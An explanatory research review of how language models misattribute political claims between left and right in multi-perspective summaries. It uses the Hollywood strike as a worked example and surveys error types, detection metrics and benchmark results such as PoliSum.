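# Do language models attribute claims to the correct political side when they summarise a story?

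## What does it mean for a summary to put a claim on the wrong side?

A multi-perspective summary briefly sets out what each political camp argues about an issue. Human editors have produced them for years. AllSides, an American news site, shows left, center and right articles on the same event side by side, with a neutral roundup by an expert. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write a summary for each camp from any set of articles. These summaries are only useful if they attribute each argument to the people who make it. If a model attributes a conservative complaint to liberals, the reader gets a false picture of both camps, even though every argument in the summary appears in the articles.

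### One strike, two accounts of it

In July 2023 Hollywood's actors joined its screenwriters on strike. The Flip Side's story on the dispute, *hollywood strike*, quotes commentators on the left and right and summarises each group's view in one sentence. The first summary says that the left supports the strikers and warns that AI will soon threaten workers in many industries. The second says, "The right argues that Hollywood's troubles stem from its embrace of leftist politics." In *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, Deas and McKeown (2024) use this story to illustrate PoliSum, a collection of about 900 such stories. They used the collection to test whether models can write the two summaries themselves.

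The passages are less clear-cut than the sentences. On the left, Alissa Wilkinson of Vox first discusses pay (the writers of a streaming hit get no share of its profits) and then AI. Chris Isidore of CNN writes that AI could easily replace background actors. Hamilton Nolan, in the Guardian, sees the strikers as the front line of two fights, one against AI and one between classes. On the right, Dan McLaughlin of the New York Post complains of endless sequels and "ham-fisted leftist agitprop", and Lou Aguilar of the American Spectator blames Disney's casting. Jim Geraghty of National Review writes mostly about AI and finds the actors' wariness understandable.

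A *side*, or perspective, is a political camp whose views a summary reports, here the American left or right. The *holder* of a claim is the person, party or side that makes or believes it. The *target* is the person, party or side it is about. In the sentence about leftist politics, the holder is the right, and the target is Hollywood and, through Hollywood, the left.

Researchers who extract opinions from news make the same distinction. *RuOpinionNE-2024* (2025) divides each opinion in Russian news texts into four parts: a source (the holder), a target, a positive or negative polarity, and the words that express it. In Aguilar's passage, the source would be the author, the target Disney, the polarity negative, and the expression "crashed and burned in a blaze of wokeness". García-Corral (2025), in *Identifying attributions of causality in political text*, asks of causal claims "who is claiming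 what and about whom?" Much of the argument over the strike consists of causal claims, since both camps are explaining why the industry is in trouble.

It can be hard to tell who holds a claim. McLaughlin writes that studios may as well replace such an uninventive workforce with machines, then adds that Hollywood's bosses seem to think the same. A summary that read "the right wants AI to replace writers" would present a columnist's jibe, and a view the columnist attributes to executives, as the position of a political camp.

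### Five errors

A summary of the strike can go wrong in several ways, and they call for different remedies. The sentences below are invented for illustration.

| Error | A wrong sentence about the strike | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-side misattribution | The left argues that Hollywood's troubles stem from its embrace of leftist politics. | The passages contain the claim, but the right's commentators make it. |
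| Attribution loss | Hollywood's troubles stem from its embrace of leftist politics. | The right's opinion now reads as fact. |
| Fabrication | The right calls on Congress to end the strikes by law. | No passage on either side makes this demand. |
| Omission | The left supports the strikers because streaming pays writers too little. | AI is missing, though all three of the left's commentators raise it. |
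| Change of strength | The right suspects that Hollywood's politics may have cost it a few viewers. | McLaughlin wrote of "alienating half the audience". |

The first of these is the main subject here, and it does not fit neatly among the errors that researchers usually study. Their general term for unsupported content in a model's output is *hallucination*. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material that the source does not contain. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defined the intrinsic kind more narrowly, as output that contradicts the source, such as a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the article gives 2019. Researchers still use both categories, for example in *Large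 Language Models Hallucination* (2025).

Fabrication is clearly extrinsic. Cross-side misattribution is intrinsic in the 2020 sense, because it misrepresents material from the source. It fits the narrower definition badly. The left's commentators don't discuss whether leftist politics hurt Hollywood, so no line in their passages contradicts the false sentence. Anyone who searches all the source passages for the claim will find it in nearly the same words, but from the other side.

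The strike also shows why a swap is sometimes only partly wrong. If a model wrote that the right worries about AI and actors' jobs, it would seem to have attributed the left's argument to the right, but Geraghty does say something close to it. *PerSphere* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by design. Each query in its test comes with two opposing claims, and the perspectives behind one claim never overlap with those behind the other. The arguments of opinion writers on opposite sides can overlap, so an accurate count of misattributions has to start from what each side's own texts contain.

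Attribution loss is harder to notice, because the sentence looks like ordinary reporting. It leaves the source field in the four-part scheme above empty, whereas cross-side misattribution fills it with the wrong name. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a classification of errors in summaries of conversations, gives a good reason to name the source: people say false things, and a summary that ties each statement to its speaker does not present the false ones as fact. The errors it lists include exaggeration and "speaker misattribution", where the summary swaps the speakers or refers to the wrong one.

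Deas and McKeown offer useful terms for describing changes of strength. They ask human raters whether a summary captures a side's stance (for or against), the object of that stance, its intensity, the reasoning behind it, and the consensus, meaning how much the side's own texts agree with each other. Replacing "supports" with "praises" changes the intensity. Consensus also matters for the strike, since a sentence beginning "the right argues" suggests more agreement than McLaughlin and Geraghty show.

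Omission is the hardest of the five to call an error, because a one-sentence summary has to leave something out and reasonable editors will disagree about what. The Flip Side's own sentence for the left, for example, leaves out pay, even though Wilkinson's passage begins with it.

### Two older tasks that look similar

Researchers tried two other ways of handling political slant before they asked models to report each side separately. In both cases they used systems that are now far out of date, and they did not measure whether the summaries attributed claims to whoever held them.

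In *NeuS* (2022), Lee, Bang and colleagues had models read a left, a center and a right article on the same event and write a single neutral summary. They collected 3,564 such triplets from AllSides, each with its human-written roundup. They measured slant by adding up the emotional charge of the loaded words in a model's summary, ignoring any word that the human roundup also used. The source articles scored 10.40 and the best model 2.53, where lower means less slant. The aim was to remove each side's framing, so a summary could succeed without telling the reader who argues what.

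Two of the failures match errors in the table. The first, an example of attribution loss, involved a story about House Democrats who had requested documents from 81 people and organisations close to Donald Trump. A model that Lee and colleagues had trained on AllSides data copied a sentence from the right-leaning article about the Russia probe being "a waste of time and taxpayer money", and gave it as the summary without indicating whose opinion it was. In the second, a summariser given a story in which Trump attacked a BuzzFeed report made up a tweet by him about the "fake news media". Lee and colleagues concluded that models can invent politically slanted content as well as wrong facts.

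Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) argued in *P^3SUM* that a faithful summary preserves the author's perspective rather than being neutral, so if an article leans left, its summary should too. They had six systems, including GPT-3.5 and the ChatGPT of the time, summarise 500 news articles. A classifier then labelled each article and summary as left, center or right. The summary's label differed from the article's in more than half of the cases, and around a quarter of the summaries drifted to the partisan extremes.

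That figure calls for considerable caution. Liu and colleagues ran the same classifier on the human-written reference summaries in two standard datasets, and the summary's label differed from the article's in 57% of one set and 61% of the other. In the second set, which consists of one-sentence summaries of BBC stories, 38% moved from left to right, according to the classifier. These shifts probably reflect errors by the classifier, which is based on American political news and may be less accurate on very short or British texts, rather than changes made by the human writers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier makes mistakes and that its three labels are coarse. Their own system, which used the classifier to guide the summary during generation, still kept the article's label only 54 to 55% of the time.

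The result of *P^3SUM* does not estimate how often models put claims on the wrong side, and even a perfect classifier would not change that. A summary of the strike could swap the two camps' arguments and keep a balanced overall tone, or it could tilt to the left while attributing every claim correctly.

### What readers already believe about their opponents

How much this error matters depends partly on how much people already know about the other side. If they know it well, they will notice a swapped claim and discount it.

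Americans judge some aspects of party opinion poorly. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl (2024), in *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans’ policy attitudes*, ran five studies with 9,405 American adults. Participants placed tokens on an 11-point scale to show where they thought 20 Democrats and 20 Republicans stood on abortion, border control or gun control. They underestimated the spread of opinion within each party, including their own, by more than a factor of two. Contrary to much earlier research, they did not consistently overestimate how extreme the average member is. Participants who saw more variety in the other party also felt warmer towards it, though this is a correlation.

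Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, asked 3,357 Americans which hateful social media posts they would remove, and which ones a typical Democrat or Republican would remove. Both parties gave priority to removing posts that attacked Black people and Jews over posts that attacked white people. Yet Democrats expected Republicans to remove anti-White posts more often, and anti-Black posts less often, than Republicans actually did. Democrats did choose to remove more than Republicans in almost every case.

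By contrast, in a British experiment, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025, *The Ideological Turing Test*) asked people on both sides of Brexit, Covid-19 vaccination and veganism to write the reasons an opponent might give. An argument passed if real holders of the view agreed with it about as much as with arguments from their own side. Between 54% and 71% of arguments passed, depending on the topic. People whose arguments passed also judged their opponents less harshly.

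These findings are compatible. Someone can know the usual arguments for leaving the European Union and still be badly wrong about how many opponents accept them, or how much those opponents disagree among themselves. Such a reader would probably notice the error in the sentence in which the left blames Hollywood's leftist politics, since it sounds absurd. A swapped claim is more likely to go unnoticed if it concerns a less familiar issue or confirms what the reader already suspects of the other side. This is an inference, because the participants in these studies did not read machine-written summaries, so the studies cannot show how much damage a misattributed claim does. Deas and McKeown also worry that summaries meant to acquaint readers with opposing views could spread misunderstanding of them.

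### The limits of left and right

Sorting claims into two camps is a simplification. In *Beyond Red vs. Blue*, Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues (2026) surveyed 10,357 American adults in November 2025 and divided them into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions about political values. The four most ideological and partisan groups make up 38% of the public, and most Americans belong to groups with more mixed views.

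People on the same political side can disagree widely. Among the group that Kiley and colleagues call No Apologies Right, 81% want a national effort to deport undocumented immigrants, compared with 27% of the Pragmatic and Polite Right. On the left, 74% of the Order and Opportunity Left consider secure borders extremely or very important, compared with 20% of Leftward Progressives. A summary that reads "the right wants mass deportation" may report its source articles accurately and still misdescribe a large part of the right.

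Deas and McKeown concede that two camps may not capture the range of political views, and say they used left and right because that was the data available. Their method would work with any set of perspectives. For now, "the right argues" can only mean that the right-leaning texts given to the model make this argument, and for the Hollywood strike those texts came from three columnists.

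## How can a wrong attribution be detected?

Checking each claim in a summary against the source articles catches fabricated claims. But a checker that searches both sides' articles together would miss a claim attributed to the wrong side, such as the false sentence about the left and Hollywood's politics.

A wrong attribution can be detected by removing the phrase that names the side, such as "the left argues that", and searching for the remaining claim separately in the left's texts and the right's texts. Searching for the whole sentence does not help, because columnists rarely write "the right argues" about themselves, so even a correct sentence may have no passage that strictly implies it. The test therefore needs texts already sorted by side, which usually means relying on an editor's label or a rating of the outlet.

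Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, found a similar gap outside politics. They asked models textbook questions that have several valid answers and requested only one perspective, such as the economic reasons why Rome fell. An answer about the army may be true but not what the user asked for. On the simplest questions, GPT-5, with the relevant facts in its prompt, gave 97.5% of the requested explanations, but these made up only 48.8% of the explanations it gave. Across all models, supplying the facts raised factual support by 46.5% on average but did much less to help models leave out other perspectives. An accuracy score can therefore improve a lot while perspectives stay mixed. These figures do not predict how often models misattribute political arguments, because no one holds or disputes the claims in this test.

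### Two checks, four outcomes

Checking a claim against each side's texts gives four possible results. The examples below are for a summary of the left's view of the strike.

| Do the left's texts support the claim? | Do the right's texts support it? | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Correct | Writers get no share of a streaming hit's profits. |
| Yes | Yes | Shared | Actors have reason to worry about AI. |
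| No | Yes | Swapped | Hollywood's troubles stem from leftist politics. |
| No | No | Invented | Congress should end the strikes by law. |

An attribution is correct if the claim appears in the texts of the side credited with it. If the left makes an argument, a summary may credit the left with it, whatever the right thinks. The other side's texts only need checking when the claim fails this test, to find out whether the summary credited the wrong side or made the claim up.

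A checker can easily misattribute a claim that both sides make. If it stops at the first supporting passage, it might find Geraghty's column in National Review and attribute the worry about AI to the right alone. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) measured how often systems find every document behind a statement when two or more documents support it. An earlier method, Attribute First, found 38% of them. The paper's own system, which merges matching claims from different documents, found 64%, but only 31% with the merging switched off. Citing the two most likely documents for every statement found 57%, but only just over half of those citations were correct.

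Two imperfect checks also make more mistakes than one. Suppose, for illustration, that each check is right 90% of the time and that their errors are independent. A swapped claim is then labelled as swapped 81% of the time and as correct or shared 10% of the time. A correct claim is labelled as swapped only 1% of the time, but a shared claim is labelled as swapped 9% of the time. The errors of real checks are probably not independent, because both sides write about the same events in similar words.

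### How the common metrics produce a score

Researchers rarely run both checks claim by claim. More often they use a standard metric to compare the summary with the source and produce a single score. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) tested whether such scores fall when a summary of one side's views contains claims that side does not make.

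ROUGE counts the words that a summary shares with a reference text. Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary, and precision is the share of the summary's words that appear in the reference. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The Flip Side's sentence for the right has 13 words. Changing "right" to "left" leaves 12 of them matching, so the false sentence scores 12/13, or 0.92. A fair paraphrase, "Conservatives blame Hollywood's decline on progressive casting and messages", shares one word with the original and has a precision of 1/9, or 0.11.

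BERTScore handles paraphrase better. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. For precision, the metric pairs each word of the summary with the most similar word in the source and averages the similarities. For recall, it pairs each word of the source with the most similar word in the summary. The paraphrase above would score much better, since "Conservatives" is close to "right" and "progressive" to "leftist". The swapped sentence would still score very well, because it differs in only one word out of 13.

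Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, criticise both metrics for measuring overall overlap, which lets a summary score well even if it turns a speaker's opposition into support. A summary can also omit a speaker with little effect on its score if someone else in the debate said something similar. Similarity may be entirely unsuitable for detecting wrong attributions. Kim and Kim found that requested and unrequested explanations were almost equally similar to the question. The arguments of two camps debating one bill are likely to be hard to tell apart for the same reason.

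SummaC, from 2022, instead uses a model trained to estimate whether one sentence implies another. It scores every pair of source and summary sentences, keeps the highest score for each summary sentence, and averages those scores. One version replaces the highest score with the output of a small trained layer that uses the full distribution of scores. SummaC's weakness is that it relies on a single source sentence to support each summary sentence. Summaries of opinion often combine arguments from several columns, and no one sentence in any column implies the combination.

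AlignScore, from 2023, checks summaries against longer passages, splitting the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A model trained on seven kinds of task, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase detection, estimates how well each chunk supports each sentence of the summary. The metric takes the highest score for each sentence and averages these scores. Like SummaC, it requires support from only one part of the source, so if the source contains both sides' texts, a claim attributed to the wrong side passes.

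To measure faithfulness, Ri and colleagues prompt an LLM judge to read the source, list the claims in the summary, mark any that the source contradicts or does not contain, and give a single score from 1 (unfaithful) to 5 (perfectly faithful). They also instruct it to take missing major arguments into account. The score therefore mixes false attribution with omission, so a summary that makes one true point and omits four could score poorly even though it attributes nothing false to anyone.

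None of these scores identifies a swap. To get the four outcomes, a researcher has to run a score on one claim at a time, once against each side's texts.

### Testing the metrics on known errors

To test whether a metric detects wrong claims, Ri and colleagues built summaries with a known number of them. They started with 50 documents from PoliSum, the collection that contains the strike story. Each document holds several passages from one side on one topic. Five graduate students took ten documents each and highlighted the excerpts containing the main arguments, at most one per passage. A language model then rewrote each excerpt as a one-sentence key point.

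They then built summaries from chosen mixtures of right and wrong points. The wrong points were either key points from the opposing side's texts or true key points that a language model had reversed. This produced 370 pairs of an article and a summary, with summaries ranging from nearly perfect to mostly wrong.

One document sets out the left's case against Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida. Its key points are that he has shown authoritarian tendencies throughout his time in office, that his plan for an election police force threatens democracy, and that his restrictions on health, protest and education contradict his claim that Florida is the freest state. The good summary contains all three. The bad one keeps the first and third but reverses the second, describing the article as praising the police plan for "strengthening democracy". It also wrongly attributes to the article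 a point from the right, that Donald Trump should put Republican leadership in Florida, and retaking the House, ahead of personal pride.

The formulas for the true scores are simple:

- Coverage = the side's own key points in the summary ÷ all the key points that side makes
- Faithfulness = the side's own key points in the summary ÷ all the key points in the summary

The bad DeSantis summary makes four points, including two of the three key points, so its coverage is 2/3, or 0.67, and its faithfulness is 2/4, or 0.50. If a side has five key points and its summary contains three of them plus one point from the other side, coverage is 3/5, or 0.60, and faithfulness is 3/4, or 0.75.

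Both scores would stay the same if the fourth point in that summary were invented instead of swapped. Perspective faithfulness therefore only sets an upper limit on cross-side misattribution. A score of 0.75 means that at most a quarter of the points are swapped, and possibly none. Separating swaps from inventions requires also counting how many of the wrong points the other side's texts support. That count would also help with reversed points, some of which may be swaps, since writers on the right may well have praised the police plan. A smaller problem in the opposite direction is that the recipe treats every point from the opposing side as wrong, even when both sides make it.

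Ri and colleagues compared each metric with the true scores in two ways. Spearman correlation measures how well the metric ranks the summaries overall, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The win rate is the share of pairs of summaries of the same article in which the metric scores the more faithful one higher. Guessing would get 0.5. The results for faithfulness were as follows.

| Metric | Correlation | Win rate |
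|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (Mistral 7B) | 0.706 | 0.537 |
| AlignScore | 0.650 | 0.773 |
| UniEval | 0.629 | 0.768 |
| MiniCheck | 0.578 | 0.747 |
| BERTScore, precision | 0.366 | 0.655 |
| ROUGE-L, precision | 0.333 | 0.714 |
| FineSurE | 0.084 | 0.216 |
| SummaC | −0.016 | 0.315 |

UniEval, MiniCheck and FineSurE are other automatic checkers of factual consistency. SummaC failed completely here, plausibly because it relies on single source sentences, while the example summaries pack several arguments into one long sentence. ROUGE-L picked the better summary surprisingly often. How the test set was built may have helped it, because a point taken from the other side's texts brings in names and phrases that the side's own texts lack, as the advice to Trump does. Word overlap would be much less useful for detecting a subtler swap, in which both sides use the same words to blame different people.

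The LLM judge has the best correlation but a win rate little better than guessing, and these results are compatible. For example, one article might have two summaries with true scores of 1.00 and 0.75, and another might have two with true scores of 0.50 and 0.25. A judge that gives both summaries of the first article a 5 and both summaries of the second a 2 has a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the true scores. But its scores don't show which summary of either article is better, so its win rate is zero if ties count as failures.

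A judge with only five possible answers will produce many more ties than AlignScore, which returns a finely graded number. Ri and colleagues do not say how they counted ties, but their results with other judges suggest that they counted them as failures. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the correlation was 0.735 and the win rate was 0.343. A judge that orders summaries so well overall is unlikely to choose the worse of two in most cases. If this reading is right, the judge's low win rate reflects the coarse scale at least as much as poor judgement, and asking for a score out of 100 might help.

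Which number matters depends on the use. Tied scores are acceptable for estimating roughly how faithful a collection of summaries is, but not for picking the best of several drafts about the same story. When Ri and colleagues later compared ways of generating summaries, they used AlignScore to measure faithfulness and kept the LLM judge for coverage, where it had a correlation of 0.707 and a win rate of 0.739.

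These figures are less precise than their three decimal places imply. For the same Mistral judge, an appendix to the paper gives 0.646 and 0.498 instead of 0.706 and 0.537. The judge's faithfulness score also correlated more strongly with coverage than AlignScore did (0.462 against 0.261), as expected from a prompt that penalises omissions. Annotators also did not fully agree on the key points. When pairs of them highlighted the same documents in a later part of the study, their highlights overlapped by 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for random highlighting.

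The judges were also all open-weight models from 2024, many of them small, so the test gives little evidence of how well a current frontier model would do. Kim and Kim used a stronger judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a narrower task, which was to answer yes or no to whether a response contained one particular line of explanation. It agreed with human annotators on 82.7% of 220 decisions. GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model from another company, agreed with Gemini at almost the same rate, 82.3%. In each comparison, about one decision in six was disputed, even with strong judges and simple questions, though some of the disagreements with annotators may be due to human mistakes.

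### Finding out who is speaking inside a text

The two-sided check can misattribute claims because it treats everything in a left-leaning column as something the left believes, and columnists quote their opponents, often to attack them. Suppose a left-leaning columnist wrote, "Conservatives claim that woke casting emptied the cinemas, and the ticket sales prove them wrong." A checker that matches claims to passages could take the first half as evidence that the left blames woke casting. To avoid this, the checker has to identify whose view each claim in the text represents.

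*An Attribution Relations Corpus for Political News* (Newell, Margolin and Ruths, 2018) describes PolNeAR, a set of 1,028 articles about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump from the year before the 2016 election. The articles come from seven outlets, including the New York Times, Politico and Breitbart. For each attribution, human annotators marked the source (the claim holder), the content, and the cue that connects them, such as "said" or "according to". They marked attributions of beliefs, intentions and feelings as well as statements.

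People easily overlook attributions. PolNeAR's annotators rechecked 56 articles from the largest earlier collection and concluded that the original annotators had found only about 42% of the attributions. In the first third of the PolNeAR corpus, its own annotators agreed 92.3% of the time that an attribution existed at a given place. They agreed less well on where it began and ended, and some of those disagreements have no right answer. In one article, friends of Clinton's husband say that his energy has matured into an elder statesman's self-assurance, and an aside between dashes describes that energy. The reader cannot tell whether the description is the friends' or the reporter's, so a summariser would have to choose and could be wrong either way.

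Newell and colleagues left out attributions inside other attributions, as in "she said he plans to appeal", partly because they are much harder to model. These are common in political argument, such as McLaughlin's remark about what Hollywood's bosses think.

Language models have had trouble even with a single layer of attribution. In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) tested seven models on news sentences such as "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The writer vouches that the company said this, but only the company vouches for the phasing out. OpenAI's o1 did best at identifying what the author believes, with an F1 score of 78.9 out of 100 (F1 combines precision and recall), but the best score for what the quoted sources believe was 25.3, from DeepSeek R1.

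That score is very low, partly because the marking was strict. An answer counted only if the model named the right source, the right event word and the right degree of certainty, all by the conventions of a corpus from 2009. But R1's most common error was naming the wrong source, in 123 of 326 cases, and often it named the author instead of the person quoted. In a summary, that mistake would attribute a quoted opponent's claim to the columnist. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

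Results look better when models are given whole news stories and marked more leniently. In *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing*, Vincent, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave six models 34 articles containing 557 sourced statements. Gemini 1.5 Pro found the most, 76.6%. The three best models correctly named the source for about 80% of the statements they found. Multiplying the two figures suggests that Gemini both found the statement and named its source about 60% of the time. Anonymous sources were especially hard. With early versions of the prompt, when someone leaked a document in which a named official made a claim, the models listed the official as the source and overlooked the leaker.

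Some apparent errors are only differences in naming. In *Actor Identification in Discourse*, Barić, Padó and Papay (2024) asked Llama 2, now an old model, who had made each claim in German newspaper reports on the 2015 migration debate. It scored 43 when the name had to match exactly and 63 when "Merkel" could stand for "Angela Merkel". A purpose-built system scored higher on exact matches but slightly lower when name variants were accepted. Combining the two gave the best scores, 59 and 70. Some of Llama 2's real mistakes were close to the right answer, such as naming the EU Commission instead of its president, Jean-Claude Juncker. That would do little harm in most political summaries, but the same kind of error becomes serious if a model replaces one senator with "Republicans".

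*Revisiting the Exit from Nuclear Energy in Germany with NLP* (2024) avoids much of the difficulty by keeping only claims whose named speaker appears in the same sentence. The reasoning is that newspapers repeat claims, so one introduced with "she said" will probably appear elsewhere with the speaker's name. This is reasonable for mapping a long debate across many articles, but it works poorly for a short opinion passage, where the author may make an argument once and never name who holds it.

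The same kind of annotation could reveal attribution loss. *FactAppeal* (2025) labels passages in news articles by whether a factual claim has a source. Labelling both an article and its summary this way would show where the summary had dropped a claim's source.

### Matching claims and articles to viewpoints

Another approach is to identify the viewpoint a claim expresses, with less focus on who said it. In *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Capture Political Viewpoints*, Fadda, Motta and colleagues (2025) matched 402 claims about immigration from British news in the summer of 2023 to nine viewpoints, such as "economic cost of immigration" or "immigrants as victims". GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, reached an F1 of 77.8 without special training, using the text around each claim. Training on examples raised this to 90.3, and adding details about the speaker from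 Wikidata, such as party and past offices, raised it to 91.7.

The scores are somewhat inflated. Human annotators agreed only moderately at first, so Fadda and colleagues removed 310 of the pairings the annotators disagreed on, which were presumably the hard ones. The trained model also did badly on three viewpoints with few examples, including both economic ones.

Speaker details improve the score because politicians usually say what one would expect of their party, but Fadda and colleagues warn that these details can mislead when someone departs from their usual position. A detector that relies on them will do worst on a Conservative who praises immigration or a Labour politician who wants to restrict it. A summariser might also attribute such claims to the wrong side, so the detector and the summariser might make the same mistake.

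*Talking Point based Ideological Discourse Analysis in News Events* (Nakshatri, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) deals directly with the American left and right. It covers 6,141 articles from 126 outlets about 24 events related to climate change, immigration, Covid-19 and the attack on the US Capitol. Most of the process uses GPT-3.5, which was already dated in 2025. The model first extracts up to four talking points from each article. Each talking point briefly summarises one thing the article discusses and records who did what to whom, whether the effect on the target is good or bad, and the angle of the story, such as economic or political.

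A clustering program then groups similar talking points, and the model gives each group a theme. For each theme, the model receives the most typical talking points from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets together, with instructions to write a viewpoint for each side that brings out the contrast. For example, on the vaccination effort in Joe Biden's Covid-19 relief bill, the left's viewpoint concerned fair distribution and healthcare reform, while the right's criticised Biden's distribution decisions.

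To test the viewpoints, Nakshatri and colleagues gave the model an article and the two viewpoints on a theme and asked which viewpoint the article fitted. If the viewpoints belong to their sides, left-leaning articles should match the left's. They labelled the viewpoints only "summary1" and "summary2" so that the model could not rely on what it associates with the words "left" and "right". The model reached an F1 of 84.8. It reached 73.4 when the viewpoints were the typical talking points from each side's outlets, without the step that contrasts them. Adding the information about actors and targets raised the score to 86.0.

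This is good evidence that the two viewpoints differ in the correct direction, but weaker evidence that every claim is on the correct side, because a viewpoint with one swapped claim could still resemble its own side's articles more than the other's. Human annotators checked more directly whether the viewpoints appeared in articles from the correct side, and found them in 70% to 94% of cases, depending on the issue and the side. In a further test on 92 viewpoint-article pairs about climate change, GPT-4o extracted evidence from the article and people judged whether it matched the viewpoint. Evidence about the topic matched 98% of the time, but evidence about the people and groups the viewpoint presents negatively matched only 80% of the time, in some cases because GPT-4o had missed relevant passages.

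All of this depends on giving every talking point the political leaning of the outlet that published it, which Nakshatri and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. They expect the rarer mislabelled points to drop out when the system looks for recurring themes, but some remain. In their example about Biden's climate agenda, the right-leaning talking points include the United Mine Workers of America's support for the agenda, because a few right-leaning outlets, including the Washington Times, reported it. The union does hold that view, but the system wrongly labels it as a view of the right.

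## How well do models keep left and right apart in opinion articles?

PoliSum, the collection that contains the strike story, is the most direct test so far of whether a model can read mixed political opinion articles and report each side separately. Deas and McKeown built it from 907 issues that The Flip Side covered between September 2018 and January 2024, and ran 11 models on it. The largest models seem to have kept the two sides apart fairly well, while several smaller ones did not, so the evidence does not fully support their conclusion that all the models struggle to summarise the intended side faithfully. The study does not count claims attributed to the wrong side, so it cannot give a misattribution rate for any model.

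### The test

Each issue comes with about ten passages by political commentators, roughly five per side. Together the passages total about 1,300 tokens, the length of one news article. The Flip Side's editors summarised each side in one sentence of about 20 tokens. They wrote mostly in their own words, and 87% of the two-word sequences in their sentences appear nowhere in the passages. Deas and McKeown left out issues without a separate summary for each side, mainly those on which the parties largely agreed. Left and right are probably easier to tell apart on the remaining issues than in everyday news, because the two sides disagree more.

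One example from Deas and McKeown concerns a California law on gig workers. A passage from the left says that Uber's business model depends on underpaying its drivers, and one from the right calls the law a bad idea. The correct summaries are opposites: the left wants Uber to treat its drivers as employees, and the right does not.

In the *mixed-perspective setting*, the model receives all the left-leaning and right-leaning passages joined together in alternating order, without labels. It must summarise the left-leaning or right-leaning perspective in one short sentence beginning "The left" or "The right", so it has to work out from the content which passages belong to which side. Deas and McKeown ran every issue once with a left-leaning passage first and once with a right-leaning one first, and averaged the results. They kept only the first sentence of each output.

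The models date from 2019 to 2024, and all are now far less capable than the best current models. BART, T5 and Flan-T5 are small language models from before ChatGPT. The other eight are Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x22B, two sizes of Vicuna, two sizes of Llama 3.0, Llama 3.3 70B, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Deas and McKeown gave BART no instruction. They forced its output to begin with "The left" or "The right" and let it continue, so those two words were the only indication of the task.

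### Low scores, and what mixing adds to them

Deas and McKeown measured faithfulness by using AlignScore to compare each summary with only the intended side's passages, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o scored 41.0 for the left and 51.8 for the right. For comparison, they also scored the source sentence closest in meaning to the editors' summary as if it were the summary, and these copied sentences scored about 97. This gap is much of the evidence that all models struggle.

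Copying is a poor baseline, though, because a sentence copied from a passage is bound to be supported by that passage, even if it represents one columnist and ignores the other four. A summary that merges several columnists' arguments in new words will score lower even if it attributes nothing to the wrong side. A comparison with the editors' own sentences would be more useful, but Deas and McKeown do not report an AlignScore for those.

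In a more helpful experiment, described in their appendix, they gave each model only one side's passages and asked for that side's summary. The model never sees the other side's passages, so low scores can't come from taking claims from them. The difference in scores between the two versions roughly shows how much harm mixing the two sides does.

| Model | Left, mixed texts | Right, mixed texts | Left, own texts only | Right, own texts only | Average change from mixing |
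|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 30.7 | 39.2 | 47.3 | 58.0 | −17.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.1 | 40.5 | 52.1 | 52.7 | −17.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 36.9 | 51.7 | 50.7 | 61.4 | −11.8 |
| Vicuna 13B | 37.2 | 54.0 | 51.6 | 60.3 | −10.4 |
| Llama 3.0 8B | 35.2 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 54.3 | −10.2 |
| BART | 21.0 | 28.9 | 30.3 | 38.4 | −9.4 |
| Flan-T5 | 35.8 | 37.8 | 42.4 | 44.6 | −6.7 |
| T5 | 12.0 | 14.7 | 16.3 | 16.8 | −3.2 |
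| GPT-4o | 41.0 | 51.8 | 44.2 | 54.2 | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.4 | 51.8 | 42.1 | 53.9 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 41.7 | 51.5 | 39.0 | 52.6 | +0.8 |

GPT-4o scores only slightly better when the other side's texts are absent, so confusion between left and right is not the main reason its scores stay in the 40s and 50s. The same is true of the two 70B Llama models. Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, by contrast, lose about a third of their score when the sides are mixed. T5 loses little because its score is low even when the sides are separate.

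If mixing lowers scores only by causing swaps, and a summary with a swapped claim scores zero, then GPT-4o's loss corresponds to swaps in about 6% of its summaries and Mistral's to swaps in about a third. These estimates are crude, and the contrast between the two models is more trustworthy than either number. Neither assumption is safe. A summary with one swapped clause may keep part of its score, in which case the true share of summaries with swaps would be higher. Mixing also doubles the amount of text, which could lower the score without any swap.

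Absolute AlignScore values are also a doubtful guide to quality. When given only one side's texts, Mistral 7B averages 52.4 and GPT-4o 49.2, though few people who had used both models would rank Mistral higher. Mistral may score higher simply because it stays closer to the source. In the mixed setting, 84% of the words in its summaries come from the passages, compared with 66% for GPT-4o.

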